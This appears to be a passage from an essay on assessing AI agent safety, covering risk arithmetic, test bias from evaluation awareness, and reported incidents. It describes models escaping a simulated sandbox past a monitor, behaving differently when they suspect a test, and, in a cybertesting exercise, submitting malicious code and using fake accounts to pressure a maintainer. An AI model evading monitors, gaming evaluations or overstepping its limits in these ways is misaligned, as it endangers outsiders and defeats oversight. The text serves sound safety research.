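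An agent's failure is much more complex than a rare word. If the event is an agent obtaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the program needs some measure of progress towards it. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the copy for issuing a delete command, which they treat as a necessary part of the event. But an agent could also destroy a file by overwriting it. If training never leads the copy towards overwriting, the estimate will probably be too low, and the observed weights may not reveal the error. The shuttle's developers had the same problem with collisions that occurred without glare.

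The experiments also cover only random variation in the output after a fixed instruction. The town's agent would receive thousands of different complaints, each with its own probability of failure, and would react to the results its tools returned. The models are small by current standards because checking the method required many runs. The results are good evidence that importance sampling works for one-in-a-billion events in generated text, but nobody has yet shown that it works for the failures of a working agent.

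### Safety cases and the judgement behind their numbers

Developers can still write a safety case for an agent, with claims supported by evidence as for the shuttle, but the kind of claim changes. One common claim is that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence for this claim is only as good as the testers' attempts to make the model succeed. Lee and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour can change markedly with different instructions or further training, so a better-written instruction next year could disprove the claim even if the model stays the same.

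Another type compares the system with whatever it replaces. The town might claim that its agent reveals private information no more often than its staff do, but it may never have measured how often its staff do so. Lee and colleagues note that developers often lack a certified baseline and rely on substitutes such as expert consensus, simulated exercises and risk scores. Their list of seven families of evidence includes expert opinion alongside tests and data from systems in service. Waymo's safety case has a firmer basis because researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash.

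Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers have long used for nuclear plants, combines measurements and judgements in one calculation. The analyst divides an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplies them. An assessment for the town's agent might look like this:

| Step | Probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send passengers' records to an outsider | 1 in 100,000 tasks | Test runs |
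| The message gets past the monitor | 1 in 10 attempts | Staged attempts |
| The recipient misuses the records | 1 in 20 leaks | Expert judgement |

The product is 1 in 20 million tasks. If the agent handles 2,000 tasks a day, such misuse would occur about once in 27 years. But if the experts would accept any figure from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 for the last step, the answer could be anything from once in 3 years to once in 270 years. Millions more measurements of the first two steps would not narrow that range.

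For the largest harms, such as an agent disabling a power grid, assessors rely on judgement for more of the steps because nothing similar has happened, and they have to estimate the severity too. They should therefore publish the source and range of every figure with the total, so that readers can see how much of it is opinion.

Even measured figures can go out of date quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions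 but not their written reasoning.

In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of escape attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic, succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. The researchers had asked for these attempts and tested a version without its usual safeguards, so the result measures ability, not how often the model would try to escape unprompted. If the town's monitor missed 45 per cent of attempts instead of 10 per cent, the estimate would change from once in 27 years to once in 6 years.

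### When the model suspects a test

The first figure in the town's assessment comes from test runs, so it is useful only if the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. A capable language model may notice that a task looks artificial and, unlike a brake line on a test rig, behave differently. According to 凤凰网, in one of the institute's tests a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation. The test was of alignment, or whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

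This threatens an assumption behind the arithmetic for miles without a failure and behind conformal prediction, namely that the test runs and the later runs are exchangeable. If they are, a run's chance of failure does not depend on whether it belongs to the test. For an agent given the same task in both settings, this means:

P(failure | test) = P(failure | real use).

If the agent behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the left side is smaller than the right, and the test result is too favourable.

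Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves in 1 of 200 tasks otherwise. Testers run 3,000 tasks, and the agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of them. Only the other 120 runs can reveal the problem, and there is a 55 per cent chance that none of them does. In that case, the testers would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rate in real use would be about five times that limit if the agent seldom suspects a test there.

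Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the chance variation but not this bias. The testers could exclude all but the 120 runs without suspicion, but 120 clean runs support a limit of only about 1 in 40. To reach 1 in 1,000, they would need about 75,000 runs in total. Even then, the runs without suspicion might be unusual, for example short tasks that offered no opportunity to misbehave. A model may also suspect a test without writing this down.

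A model could suspect a test and act no differently, so the figure of 96 per cent does not by itself show that the test results are wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this unchanged behaviour evaluation invariance and distinguishes it from awareness. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much.

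Developers could estimate this missing number by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in how obviously they are tests. If the model misbehaved equally often in both, the 96 per cent would matter much less. However, the less obvious version might also contain clues that the researchers had not noticed, which would weaken the comparison.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main basis for control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing their authorisation. Evidence from real tasks largely avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but it comes only after release, as Waymo's mileage does.

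### What one incident can establish

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that the institute then reviewed 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise with several models. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

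Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.2, went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

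The records show what the agents did and under what conditions. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and it accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Neither those choices nor the model is a sufficient root cause on its own, since the model had the same exercise in all 43 runs and stayed within its limits in 34.

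Nine of the 43 runs is a rate of 21 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 11 to 35 per cent from chance alone. This rate comes from one exercise with the safeguards off, so it does not show how often the model would attack anyone while working for an ordinary customer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) rebuilt the exercise in simulation to find out why the model acted as it did. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

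These replications show that the behaviour was not a single accident. They cannot establish whether the model attacked because it believed the people were simulated, or whether its written reasoning was a rationalisation of a choice that had other causes. When Uber replayed the Tempe crash, its software could not recognise the replay, but a language model might, so investigating by replay has the same weakness as testing before release. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because the maintainer would have been equally at risk whatever the model had concluded.

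The same uncertainty affects any claim that the fault is fixed. Newer models had a lower attack rate in the replications, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The lower rate could come from better training, or from the newer models being better at noticing that they are being tested.

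Failure analysis is also limited to the failures that someone has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence that it missed no comparable cases, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the search, so the result depends partly on how well one model detects another's misconduct.

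The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. This protects outsiders during those tests, whichever explanation of the model's behaviour is right. A customer who needs an agent to work on the internet cannot turn off its access.
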